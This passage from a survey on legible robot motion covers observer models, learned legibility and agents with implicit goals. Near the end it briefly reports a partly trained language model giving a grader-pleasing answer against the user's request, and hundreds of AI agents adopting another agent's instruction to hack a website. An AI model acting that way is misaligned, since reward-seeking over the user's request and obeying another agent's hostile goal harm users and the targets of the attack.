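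A designer can measure priors fairly easily by asking people, before the robot moves, where they expect it to go. Their answers may not apply to new goals, or even to the same goals at another time of day. Leaving a goal out gives it a prior of zero, so giving a doubtful goal a small prior is safer than omitting it.

### When the observer expects different behaviour

The simplest error is a wrong value of β. Suppose the planner uses a β of 1, but the observer expects a much less reliable robot, with a β of 0.25. After two steps west, the observer's belief in A is 0.73 instead of the 0.98 the planner predicts, and it is only 0.82 when the robot arrives. West is still the right way to start, but the planner greatly overestimates the observer's confidence.

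A β that suits one task can be badly wrong for another, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Miura and Zilberstein used 1 for mazes and blocks but 0.25 for the vehicle at a crosswalk, where the differences between Q-values were much larger. Lepers and colleagues used the equivalent of β = 100, but this doesn't imply an almost perfect agent, because each move in their mazes reduces the reward by only 0.01. A wasted step therefore counts for about as much as it does on the grid with β = 1.

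The observer may also see where the robot ends up but not what it tried to do. Miura and Zilberstein handle this by adding up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led to the new position. If 20% of moves on the grid go in a random direction, a visible step west raises the observer's belief in A to 0.80 instead of 0.88. A planner that assumes the observer can see its actions makes a larger error when a move fails. If the robot tries to go west and slips north, the planner puts the observer's belief in A at 0.88, but the observer saw a step north and is still at 0.50.

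#### Observers who see only part of the route

An observer in a large room may miss the most informative part of a robot's route. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni studied this in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), using a simulated robot waiter that served one of two tables. Five seats at one table faced different directions, and an observer in each had a 120-degree field of view. The paper's legibility score weights each point on the route by how visible it is from a given seat, from zero outside the field of view to one at its centre, rather than giving early points the most weight.

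The model also now infers the goal by comparing the goals using only the robot's current position, its starting point and the positions of the tables. It no longer uses the whole path so far, since the observer may not have seen it.

In an online study, 300 people each watched 60 videos and moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching. The new paths lengthened the final period in which people at the two seats with the poorest views were continuously right about the goal, whichever table the robot was going to. The paths also helped people at a third seat when the robot was coming to their own table, but they didn't help people with better views.

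More time in view wasn't enough by itself. For the fourth seat, the visible share of the robot's route to that table rose from 41% to 100% with no improvement, perhaps because the beginning of the original path was already visible. When the robot was coming to their table, people in three of the seats also became unsure again more often. In the worst case, this happened an average of 0.81 times per video, up from 0.38.

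Participants' comments suggest a deeper problem with the model. When asked how they had worked out the destination, 158 mentioned the robot's direction of movement and 92 mentioned its eyes or where it was looking. Only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables, which is what the formula uses. People don't always know what they base a judgement on, but the timing of their confusion also suggests that they relied on heading. Many moments of confusion came just after a sharp turn, even though the formula gave the right table a high probability throughout. An observer who judges by the robot's heading uses a different rule from the planner, and no value of β can correct this mismatch.

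Taylor and colleagues' method plans a path without human answers, but it requires information about where the observer sits and looks. A planner can apply it to a new table as soon as the layout is available. The method transfers less well to other observers, because a path made for one seat was often less clear from the others.

The partially observable planner of Lepers and colleagues goes further by working out what the observer would infer from not seeing the agent. In one maze, the agent took the shortest route when the observer was certain to notice it in any visible cell, but took a longer route with more visible cells when the chance of being noticed in each fell to 50%. This planner also uses no human data, and a designer can add goals by solving the larger problem again. The designer still has to specify the observer by hand, as someone who calculates probabilities exactly and expects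 efficient behaviour.

#### Observers who know about the signal

Most goal recognition models assume that the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. Miura and Zilberstein call this the keyhole setting, and the assumption no longer holds once people learn that a robot is trying to be legible. Suppose the grid has a third goal, E, straight ahead at (0,4). An observer who expects only efficient behaviour assigns E a probability of 0.45 after a step north, because that step is efficient for all three goals. An observer who knows that a legible robot would go west for A and east for B can conclude from the same step that the goal is E.

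Expecting an agent to signal its goal helps when the agent is in fact signaling, but otherwise it can leave the observer certain of the wrong goal. An ordinary robot bound for A may well go north first, and an observer who expects signals will take this as proof that it is going to E. The same reasoning works against a deceptive agent, because an observer who suspects a trick may infer X when the agent makes a show of heading for Y.

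Miura and Zilberstein point out that an OAMDP can use an observer model that includes this reasoning. But to predict what such an observer would conclude, the planner must first compute a legible policy for every goal on the list, then plan again with those policies as the expected behaviour. If the observer also anticipates this second round of planning, the planner would need a third.

### Learning the observer model from people

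A designer can learn a formula from people's guesses instead of correcting an existing one piece by piece. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) presents a system in which people watch a robot arm's path and guess its goal, and a neural network learns to predict the share who will choose each goal.

The network scores each point on the path separately, using only the point's position relative to one possible goal. Adding up these scores gives a total for that goal. An exponential rule like the one in the Boltzmann formula then turns the totals into probabilities. Because the network scores each goal separately, it can handle new goal positions and longer goal lists without retraining.

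In their experiments, however, Wallkötter and colleagues used four formulas from earlier research instead of human guesses. They generated 100,000 paths in 250 simulated scenes with two, three, five or six cubes as goals, labelled the paths with each formula, and trained a separate model on each formula's labels. With cubes in new positions, accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 100%, depending on the formula. With four or eight cubes, numbers not used in training, it ranged from 89.3% to 99.6%. One formula evaluates the path from the observer's viewpoint, and the network learned it fairly well too.

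These results show that the network can imitate several hand-made observers and apply what it has learned to new goals. They don't show whether it can imitate a person, whose guesses would be noisier and might follow none of the formulas. The network's design could also make this harder, because it scores positions without regard to their order. The same points visited in reverse would get the same total, so it is hard for the network to represent an observer who relies on heading.

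The amount of data needed is the main obstacle. SLOT-V needed about 10,000 different paths to reach 80% accuracy, and the older method the researchers compared it with needed about ten times as many. The researchers accept that 10,000 is too many for people to label by hand. Having ten people guess the goal of each path would take 100,000 guesses. Fitting only a few numbers, such as β and the priors, would need far fewer guesses, but it would keep the original formula and its mistakes.

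SLOT-V doesn't fix an incomplete list either, because its probabilities still add up to one over the goals it receives. A designer could add a "none of these" option, but the network would have to be trained on examples of people choosing it.

*Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) uses no observer model. A humanoid robot reaches for one of several coloured buttons, and a person presses a button of the same colour as soon as they feel sure which one it is reaching for. The robot gets a higher reward when the pair finish quickly and correctly. It tries variations of its movement and keeps those that earn more reward, so it learns to reveal its goal early without estimating what the person believes.

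Thirty people took part, and the robot's movements became more legible. Movements tuned to one person were also easier for others to read, so a robot may not need to start again with each new partner. How well the movements carried over to other people depended on how the program represented them. In an earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*, robots also learned from joint tasks to make their intentions easier to predict.

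This approach avoids wrong assumptions about priors, β and heading because the reward comes from what people do. However, every variation the robot tries takes up a person's time, and the person's response shows only how well the movement worked, not why. The robot also learns movements for particular buttons rather than a rule about observers. Wallkötter and colleagues point out that a robot that learns a policy this way generally needs retraining, and often new data, when its surroundings change. That would be a serious limitation for a list of thousands of goals.

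### Scoring a policy with its own observer

Many of these errors go unnoticed because researchers often evaluate a policy with the same observer model they used to produce it. Miura and Zilberstein did this for their OAMDP results, as did Lepers and colleagues for theirs. Such a test can show that the search method works and how much task reward the agent gives up, but it can't show that the observer model is right, because any mistake in the model affects the policy and its score in the same way.

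The next table gives scores for the first section's two routes to A, one going west first and the other north first. The planner always considers only A and B, but the observer may also consider a third goal.

| Goals the observer considers | Legibility score, west first | Legibility score, north first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| A, B and D | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| A, B and C | 0.59 | 0.54 |

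A circular evaluation reports only the first row, in which going west first raises the score by 0.40. If the observer also considers D, the gain is 0.24, and if the observer considers C instead, it is 0.05. A designer can run this check without participants by scoring a finished policy against observers with other goals, priors and values of β. The check will reveal a policy that depends heavily on one assumption, but it covers only the alternatives the designer thinks of.

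Tests with people are better, and some have had good results. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 20 people steered a simulated robot towards one of two neighbouring objects. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked them which object the robot had inferred they wanted. They answered correctly in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and in 96% to 99% with legible assistance. The online study of PoLMDP robots also used human judgements.

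The shared autonomy study did not test the important case where the robot is confident about the wrong object. Legible movement should make the mistake easier to notice, but the researchers warn that strong assistance could make it harder to override. An incomplete goal list makes such mistakes more likely, because if the person wants an object that isn't on the list, the robot may become confident in one of the two that are.

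Human tests can reveal wrong priors and wrong expectations about behaviour, but in most of them participants are given the goal list. They saw two goals in the exaggeration study, two tables in the restaurant study and two objects in the shared autonomy study. A policy could do well in all of these and still confuse someone who doesn't know the options. Testing the list as well requires letting people name the goal in their own words, as participants did when they typed guesses at the word an agent was spelling with blocks.

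## Neural-network policies with named goals

Most of the planners described so far need a value for every state or a search through many states. Neither is possible when the state is the view down a long tunnel or the positions of nine moving agents. Neural networks solve this problem because they can estimate how good an action is in a state they have never seen. In every method in this section, though, someone still has to name the true goal and at least one alternative before the agent moves.

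### Making a trained network legible

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, ran the tunnel experiment from the first section. They call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies. They train one policy for each intention and keep all the Q-values. They then correct the true policy's Q-values as described in the first section, adding α times the logarithm of the observer's probability for that policy to each one. The modelled observer starts with equal priors.

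The logarithm is zero for an action that makes the observer certain of the true policy and negative for any other action, so the correction matters most when the best action for the task would also suit other policies.

In the journal version, Persiani and Hellström describe the method as a wrapper around a finished agent. A designer can change the observer model without retraining the agent, which would be necessary if legibility were part of the training reward. But the added term covers only the next action, so the agent doesn't plan ahead for legibility.

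In the tunnels, the agent sees 20 cells ahead in a passage 12 cells wide. At each step it moves up, moves down or stays in place. It earns 1 point for a cell of its own colour and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ends the run. Even if each of the 240 visible cells could only be free or blocked, there would be about 10⁷² possible views, far too many to store in a table.

Persiani and Hellström trained one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on 30,000 tunnels that each contained a single colour. To get four policies, they ran the same network four times at each step, showing it the cells of one colour each time. A fifth colour would need no more training, only one more run of the network per step. This works because walking on green cells takes the same skill as walking on red ones. A robot that might be fetching a cup or mopping the floor would have to learn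 each task separately.

The next table shows results over 200 runs with four colours. The colour rows give the reward collected as a share of the maximum available.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Own colour | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Other colours | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
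| Success rate | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The agent became more legible mainly by avoiding the other three colours, although nobody programmed it to. At α = 1 it stepped on them half as much as before and lost little of its own reward. Raising α from 1 to 5 added only 0.03 to legibility and lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. In some illustrated cases with a high α, the agent kept so far from blue cells that it never reached its red goal cells, even with no obstacle in the way.

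The legibility score is the average probability that the observer would give the true policy after seeing one action, with no memory of earlier ones. Guessing among the four colours would score 0.25. The score can't stay high as the number of colours grows. After any action, the observer's probabilities across the colours add up to one, so with three possible actions in a given state, the average score across four equally likely colours can't exceed 0.75. With 100 colours, it can't exceed 0.03. An observer who remembers the whole run could still identify the colour, but the score doesn't measure that.

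Persiani and Hellström used the same network for the agent and the observer, and no people took part. The figures therefore show that the agent became more legible to its own network. This evaluation is circular in the way discussed in the previous section.

#### Policies in place of destinations

Comparing policies rather than destinations lets legibility apply to more kinds of tasks. The tunnel agent has no destination, so a planner can't measure its distance from a goal. The same method could apply to a robot that patrols a building indefinitely, or to one that might be working quickly or carefully. The designer also doesn't have to define a distance between states; defining one is easy for a robot arm but hard for many other tasks. The observer's Q-values can differ from the agent's, although neither experiment tested this.

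The method still needs alternatives to compare with the true policy. If the true policy is the only candidate, the observer gives it a probability of 1 whatever the agent does. The logarithm is then always zero, and the legible agent behaves exactly like the ordinary one. Someone has to decide which other policies an observer might have in mind and then train them, or find a shortcut like the interchangeable colours. An agent with no named goal doesn't come with a ready-made set of alternatives.

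### Learning to move a robot arm

Before these experiments, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2020) had used neural networks to make robot arms legible. In *An Actor-Critic Approach for Legible Robot Motion Planner*, they trained two networks together. One controlled the speeds of the arm's joints, and the other used the last 10 positions of the robot's hand to predict the next 20. The first network received a reward when the predicted path came closer to the true target than to any other target. The second learned from the movements the first produced.

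This training used no human data. Zhao and colleagues assumed that if a small network could learn to predict the arm, a person could too. They tested this assumption by having people watch recorded movements towards a left, middle or right target and mark their guesses. People performed better with this approach than with a baseline or a version that made no predictions. In the same year, Bied and Chetouani's *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories* studied ways to include an observer's feedback in the training itself.

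More recently, researchers have trained diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, on demonstrations. They add random noise to recorded movements and teach a network to estimate the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it in small steps until a plausible movement remains. A network that also receives a goal produces movements towards that goal. One widely used version, Diffusion Policy, generates a short sequence of actions at a time.

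#### Steering away from the other goal

In 2024, Bronars, Cheng and Xu, in *Legibility Diffuser*, showed how to get legible movements from such a network. During training, they sometimes hide the goal, so the network also learns what demonstrators do when the goal is unknown. At each denoising step, the program then combines three noise estimates:

combined estimate = (1 + w) · ε(true goal) − κ · w · ε(other goal) − (1 − κ) · w · ε(no goal)

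Each ε is the network's estimate under the condition in brackets. The weight w sets how strongly to favour legible movement, and κ sets how much of that weight goes on avoiding the other goal. (The printed formula has the true goal in the second term as well, but the accompanying text makes clear that it should be the other goal.)

The subtraction works because each noise estimate points roughly away from likely actions. With κ = 1, the program therefore favours actions approximately in proportion to

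p(a | s, true goal) × [p(a | s, true goal) / p(a | s, other goal)]ʷ

The action multiplies an observer's odds on the true goal by the ratio in brackets. On the two-goal grid from the first section, this ratio is 7.4 for a step west and 1 for a step north. Setting w = 1 raises the probability that a Boltzmann-rational robot goes west from 44% to 86%. Persiani and Hellström use a similar calculation, adding the logarithm of a probability to a Q-value.

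A large w can push the arm into positions that the demonstrations never covered, from which it often can't recover. Bronars and colleagues therefore reduce w during the movement. In the simulated reaching task, w started at 7.5 and halved after each block of actions, falling below 1 after three blocks. This also keeps w highest early in the movement, when legibility matters most.

The method was tested on reaching for one of two neighbouring blocks and on a simulated kitchen. The reaching score adds up the arm's distance from the wrong block, with more weight on early moments, and is scaled so that the least legible demonstration scores 0 and the most legible scores 1. In simulation, the method scored 1.14 and ordinary Diffusion Policy scored 0.77. On a real arm, they scored 0.68 and 0.42. Both methods succeeded in 100% of attempts in simulation and 97% on the real arm.

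In the kitchen, the robot had to move five of seven objects. That allows 21 goals, but each test compared only two, which differed by one object. A legible robot should handle the distinguishing object early. The last column of the next table shows the score for going straight to that object.

| Position of the distinguishing object in the usual order | Diffusion Policy | Legibility Diffuser | Straight to the object |
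|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Sixth | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The demonstrators had always handled the objects in the same order, so the robot could not learn to go to the sixth object first. The data therefore limited the robot more than the computation did. A longer goal list would make this limit tighter, because the detour a target needs depends on which other goals are nearby. A wide swing to the left is useful when the other block is on the right, but not when there are blocks on both sides.

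Bronars and colleagues measured legibility only with these formulas and left a user study for later.

#### Comparing with every goal at once

With κ = 1, the formula includes only one rival goal. Like the ratio in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, it does not account for how many other goals an action might suit. The program could subtract estimates for more rivals, but each would need another run of the network at every denoising step.

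Using the estimate with no goal would take less computation. This estimate describes what demonstrators do in a given state, averaged over all their goals, much like the average policy in the information reward of Strouse and colleagues. Setting κ to 0 would compare the true goal with the whole collection using a single extra run, whether the collection held ten goals or 1,000.

Bronars and colleagues got the best results with κ at 0.9 or 1.0, which puts all or nearly all the weight on the single rival goal. This makes sense with two goals, because the average includes the true goal and so differs less from it than the rival does. On the two-goal grid, a step west is 7.4 times as likely under A as under B, but only 1.8 times as likely under A as on average. With 1,000 equally likely goals, an action that is likely under only one of them would be up to 1,000 times as likely under that goal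 as on average. The no-goal estimate might therefore work much better with long lists of goals than it did in these tests, if the demonstrations cover all the goals.

#### Choosing how legible to be

Legibility Diffuser is designed to find the most legible movement it can. Legibility Modulator, by Shi and colleagues, lets the user choose any legibility level from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). Its training data consists of many curved paths to each target, ranked by a legibility score.

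To calculate the score quickly, Shi and colleagues replace the observer's reasoning about the whole path with a formula for a single position. They place a Gaussian, or bell curve, over each goal and treat its height at the robot's position x as the probability of seeing the robot there if that were its goal. With equal priors, the belief in goal g is

P(g | x) = exp(−|x − g|² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−|x − g′|² / 2σ²)

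where the sum runs over all the goals g′ and σ sets the width of the curves. The score adds up the logarithm of this probability for the true goal along the path, giving early positions more weight.

The formula takes little compute, but it describes an unusual observer. On the two-goal grid with σ = 2, the belief in A is 0.73 after one step west and 0.88 after two. If the robot then goes straight north, the belief stays at 0.88, even when the robot is standing on A. If the robot instead keeps going west past A, the belief keeps rising and reaches 0.998 at (−6,0).

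Goals close together are a bigger problem. If the robot could be heading for A or for D, which is one cell west of A, an observer with σ = 2 gives A a probability of only 0.53 when the robot is at A. A smaller σ would separate the two goals, so a designer would have to choose σ to suit the spacing of the goals.

The program first generates a path of eight points with the requested legibility, then a second diffusion model turns it into actions. Shi and colleagues tested this on reaching for one of two targets, in a two-dimensional setting and with a simulated arm in three dimensions. The table shows how well each method kept away from the wrong target when they asked for the most legible movement. Higher scores are better.

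| Method | 2D, red target | 2D, green target | 3D, red target | 3D, green target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 1.54 | 1.23 | 3.05 | 3.24 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 1.97 | 1.67 | 3.85 | 3.95 |
| Legibility Modulator | 1.96 | 1.65 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Most legible demonstrations | 2.02 | 1.69 | 3.94 | 3.74 |

The two legible methods were about equally good, and every method always reached its target. The advantage of Legibility Modulator is control, since its own legibility score improved smoothly as the requested level rose. No people took part, so it isn't clear whether an observer would notice the intermediate levels.

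The first network's input could suit long goal lists because it is the same size for two goals as for 200. The input is a picture of the observer's beliefs, in which each point shows how strongly that position suggests the true goal. The network would still need training on crowded scenes, since it has been trained on only two targets at a time.

#### Exaggerating only when necessary

Legible movement wastes time when the goal is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) add two small networks to an already trained Diffusion Policy. One is trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The program draws an ellipse between the robot and its target, and uses the legible style if another goal lies inside it and the efficient style otherwise.

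They compared this with their own reproduction of Legibility Diffuser because no official code was available. When two blocks were close together, the new method scored 0.70 for keeping away from the wrong one and 0.43 for efficiency, compared with 0.89 and 0.13 for Legibility Diffuser. When the blocks were far apart, the new method's efficiency rose to 0.80, compared with 0.31 for Legibility Diffuser. Overall, the new method's movements were much shorter, but they were less legible in difficult scenes.

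The ellipse becomes less useful as the number of goals grows. If it covers a tenth of the workspace and the other goals are placed at random, the chance that at least one of them falls inside it is 10% with one other goal, 65% with 10, and 96% with 30. With 30, the robot would almost always exaggerate. The tests used only two goals, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues leave larger numbers of goals and user studies to future work.

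### Teams of learning agents

In a team, a legible agent helps another agent decide what to do, so researchers can measure whether legibility improves task performance. Liu and colleagues found a clear benefit in the leader–follower maze described earlier, using an ordinary table of Q-values. With a deep Q-network and the same reward, the agents scored −0.11 instead of 0.89, and training took 12.8 hours instead of 1.3. The legibility reward raised the network's success rate by about 10 percentage points, but a larger legibility reward made it collapse.

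Their second task had three agents and six landmarks in continuous space, so a table could not be used. The second agent could see only the first, and the third could see only the second, so the goal had to be conveyed from each agent to the next. Results depended heavily on the learning algorithm. The two versions that beat the best method without legibility used algorithms designed for continuous actions, while the one that only matched it used a deep Q-network.

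The results may be uneven partly because the leader's network doesn't receive everything its reward depends on. Its inputs are what it observes, its own goal and its estimate of its teammates' goals. The legibility reward measures changes in what the teammates believe about the leader, but the network doesn't receive their current belief. Liu and colleagues prove that the reward gives an agent no incentive to go round in circles if observers always hold the same belief when the agent is in the same state. A Bayesian observer usually doesn't meet this condition, as discussed in the third section. Including the belief in the network's input would address this and would add one number per goal.

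*Teammates, Am I Clear?* uses deep Q-networks to extend the PoLMDP, which scores each action without tracking beliefs, to teams. During training, all the agents first learn to do the task well together, and then the leader learns a legible policy while its teammate's policy stays fixed. The teammate can use the other agents' actions during training but acts on its own afterwards.

In the first test, two agents had to meet at each of six food items in an order that only the leader knew. On grids of 10 by 10 to 20 by 20 cells, a follower with a legible leader identified each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner than one with an ordinary leader. On smaller grids, the gain was a step or less. Teams with a legible leader also finished the whole task in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes. On the other two, 5 by 5 and 8 by 8, the difference was only about one step.

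In the second test, two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away from them. On a 10 by 10 grid, a legible leader reduced the average time from about 113 steps to 90. On the larger grids it made no difference to the average, which was about 135 steps at 15 by 15 and 315 at 20 by 20. The follower still identified the next prey slightly sooner at 15 by 15, but not at 20 by 20. A larger grid gave the leader better ways to signal when the food stood still, but it also gave moving prey more ways to escape. The researchers suggest that prey on a large grid have more room to group together while the leader is signalling.

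The followers in both tests were programs that inferred the goal with Bayes' rule. The tests show that legible behaviour can help a teammate with a suitable observer model, but they do not measure how much it would help a person.

These tests also show a way to keep the goal list short. Six food items can be ordered in 720 ways and seven prey in 5,040, but the follower only has to infer the next target. The list therefore never has more than seven entries, and it shrinks as the team makes progress. This works only for tasks that divide into separate stages.

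### Larger states, short lists

| Work | What grew | Agents | Goals compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persiani and Hellström | States: a view of 240 cells | 1 | 4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Actions: continuous speeds for each joint | 1 | 3 |
| Bronars and colleagues | Actions: sequences of arm movements | 1 | 2 |
| Shi and colleagues | Actions: arm movements at a chosen level of legibility | 1 | 2 |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | Actions: arm and vehicle movements that adapt to the scene | 1 | 2 |
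| Liu and colleagues | Agents, and states in continuous space | 3 | 6 |
| *Teammates, Am I Clear?* | Agents, and states on grids of up to 400 cells | 2, plus 7 prey | 6 or 7 |

The state spaces have grown much larger, but the goal lists have not. Nine agents on a grid of 400 cells can have about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations of positions, yet the longest goal list here has seven entries. The PoLMDP mazes, which used no neural networks, had up to ten goals.

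Computing time explains only part of this. A Q-network needs one run per goal at each step, which is quick even for 1,000 goals. Diffusion models are slower. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues' system takes about five seconds to generate a movement, so running the network for 1,000 goals one after another would take about 83 minutes, although a computer can process many goals at once.

Some of the networks have to be retrained when a goal is added, because the size of their input depends on the number of goals. Zhao and colleagues feed in the distance to every target, Jacquet Crétides and colleagues feed in the coordinates of every goal, and Liu and colleagues give each landmark its own on-off input. The one-colour views and the picture of the observer's beliefs avoid this problem.

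Researchers would also have to measure legibility differently. All three diffusion studies reward an arm for keeping away from the one wrong object. With 50 objects on the table, moving away from one usually means moving towards another, and the score has no rule for deciding which of them matters.

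## Agents whose objective is not explicitly represented

In all the neural-network methods described so far, someone specified a colour, a target for a robot hand or the next item of food as the goal before the agent moved. An agent has an explicit objective when a person can read its goal or reward directly from a named part of the agent or its input. Many trained networks have no such part. A network that plays a video game may receive only the picture on the screen and produce only the next button press. The training program uses a reward to shape the network, but the finished network runs without it.

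### Four meanings of "goal"

People use the word "goal" for at least four things. The training reward is the score that training increases. The instruction is what someone tells the agent to do at run time. An internal representation is a pattern inside the network that steers the agent, so changing the pattern changes where the agent heads. The behavioural goal is whichever objective best predicts what the agent does, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to it.

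All four can differ in one robot. Suppose a designer trains a robot on the open grid by rewarding it for reaching a lamp, which always stands under a window at A, (−2,4). Later somebody moves the lamp to C, (−6,0), and a user tells the robot to go to the door at B, (2,4). The robot still goes to A. The pattern that steers it might respond to the window. Someone who had watched the robot only on this map could predict its behavior just as well with the goal "reach the cell at (−2,4)", and would discover the difference only if the window moved.

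A legible planner would act differently depending on which of these it took as the true goal. The table assumes that the observer considers A, B and C equally likely and that β is 1.

| Meaning of "goal" | Place | Most legible first step | Belief in that place afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | C | West | 0.59 |
| Instruction | B | East | 0.74 |
| Internal representation or behavioural goal | A | North | 0.45 |

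If the designer used the training reward to choose a legible first step and then let the network control the robot, the robot would signal C but go to A.

### The missing input

The argument that nobody can compute legible behaviour for such a network has three premises:

1. A legible planner takes the true goal as an input.
2. It also needs the behaviour that the observer would expect under each alternative goal.
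3. A network trained on reward may contain neither of these in a form that anyone can read.

If all three are true, the calculation can't start.

The claim that legibility requires a true goal and alternatives to it is well supported. Persiani and Hellström's method starts from a fixed set of trained policies and assigns a probability of 1 to the one in use. Strouse and colleagues use an information reward that has no observer model, but their method still gives the agent a goal in each episode and compares its policies for different goals.

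The argument applies only to what the network itself contains. A person could still supply a goal by reading the instruction or inferring one from behaviour, so the practical question is how good those substitutes are. Even finding the true goal would not be enough, because a network trained on a single task has one policy, and knowing that policy's goal doesn't show how the network would behave if it had a different one. The tunnel agent's interchangeable colours avoided this problem, but for most tasks a designer would have to train or plan the behaviour for each alternative goal separately.

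### Goals in the input

Goal-conditioned policies take the goal as an input, so the premise about unreadable networks is false for them. A designer can read the goal from that input, then run the same network with other goals to see what it would do. This works as long as the network responds to the goal input. Training encourages it to respond for the goals and maps used in training, but the robot in the lamp example shows that a network can learn to ignore an input that never matters during training.

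Language models also receive their goals as readable instructions. Changing a few words of the instruction gives an alternative goal, and running the model again shows the behaviour to expect under it. This makes a long list of goals easier to produce for language models than for any other kind of agent in this field. However, the instruction is a good label for the model's goal only if the model follows it.

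A model may follow it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use a model makes of its abilities towards a given goal:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy ruler. They estimate its measuring skill separately, by asking it only to measure a block. Suppose a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and the model could average 17 cm by making full use of its measuring skill. If it averages 16 cm, its score is 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice.

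The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was just one step in a larger task. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are dated. The measure could still help a legibility method choose β, because a model that pursues its instruction weakly is like a Boltzmann-rational agent with a low β. But the measure can't identify the goal, since the researchers chose the goal and scored the model against it.

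A model may also follow something other than the user's instruction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In July 2026, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face from an instruction written by another AI agent rather than a human.

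### Goal representations inside a network

If the input doesn't determine the goal, a researcher can look for it in the network's internal activity. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from that activity.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a probe on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid 7 to 15 cells wide and had to move to a marked goal cell, one step at a time. The probe took the model's activity and a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

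The probe labelled the true goal cell correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid. These figures overstate its accuracy because it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. When it had to choose a single cell, its choice was still less than two steps from the goal on average. The information wasn't stored in a simple form. On 11 by 11 grids, a two-layer network identified 75.7% of all cells correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%.

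The decoded maps helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the right goal with an imprecise idea of where things were. A legibility method could use such maps to distinguish an agent with an unexpected goal from one with a mistaken belief.

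But a pattern that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect the agent's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a version of the map where the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing it in one layer, at the kind of positions the probe had read, had no useful effect. The model's choice of action changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the words describing the map or just before the answer. They describe establishing a causal link between the representations and the behaviour as an open challenge.

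These experiments therefore weaken the premise about unreadable networks, but they don't refute it, because the prompt stated the goal and the researchers trained the probe on maps where they knew the answer. Such labels don't exist for an objective that nobody has named. In another test, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model's behaviour revealed this attraction, but a probe for the goal square wouldn't have.

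### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. This could supply the reward that the legible planner lacks, but more than one reward usually explains the same behaviour.

Suppose a robot stands at the left end of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a lamp in cell 4. It has four steps, and at each one it can move left, move right or wait. It moves right all four times. The table shows five rewards that would explain this behavior, and what each predicts the robot would do with eight steps in a corridor of nine cells, with the lamp still in cell 4.

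| What earns points | Total for four steps right | Best total for any other route | Prediction in the longer corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step that ends at the lamp | 1 | 0 | Stops at the lamp |
| 10 for each step that ends at the lamp | 10 | 0 | Stops at the lamp |
| 1 for each step that ends at the far wall | 1 | 0 | Goes on to the wall |
| 1 for each step to the right | 4 | 3 | Goes on to the wall |
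| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Could do anything |

Researchers divide this ambiguity into two kinds, as Armstrong and Mindermann recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). In the first kind, the rewards differ only by a positive multiplier or an added constant, which never changes the best behaviour, so the two lamp rewards are equivalent for most purposes. In the second, different goals lead to the same actions in a particular setting, as the lamp and the wall do in the short corridor, but an observer could in principle tell them apart by watching an optimal agent on every possible map.

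Even the scale of the reward matters for legibility, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. If a method recovers the reward only up to scale, the planner therefore cannot determine how strong its signals are.

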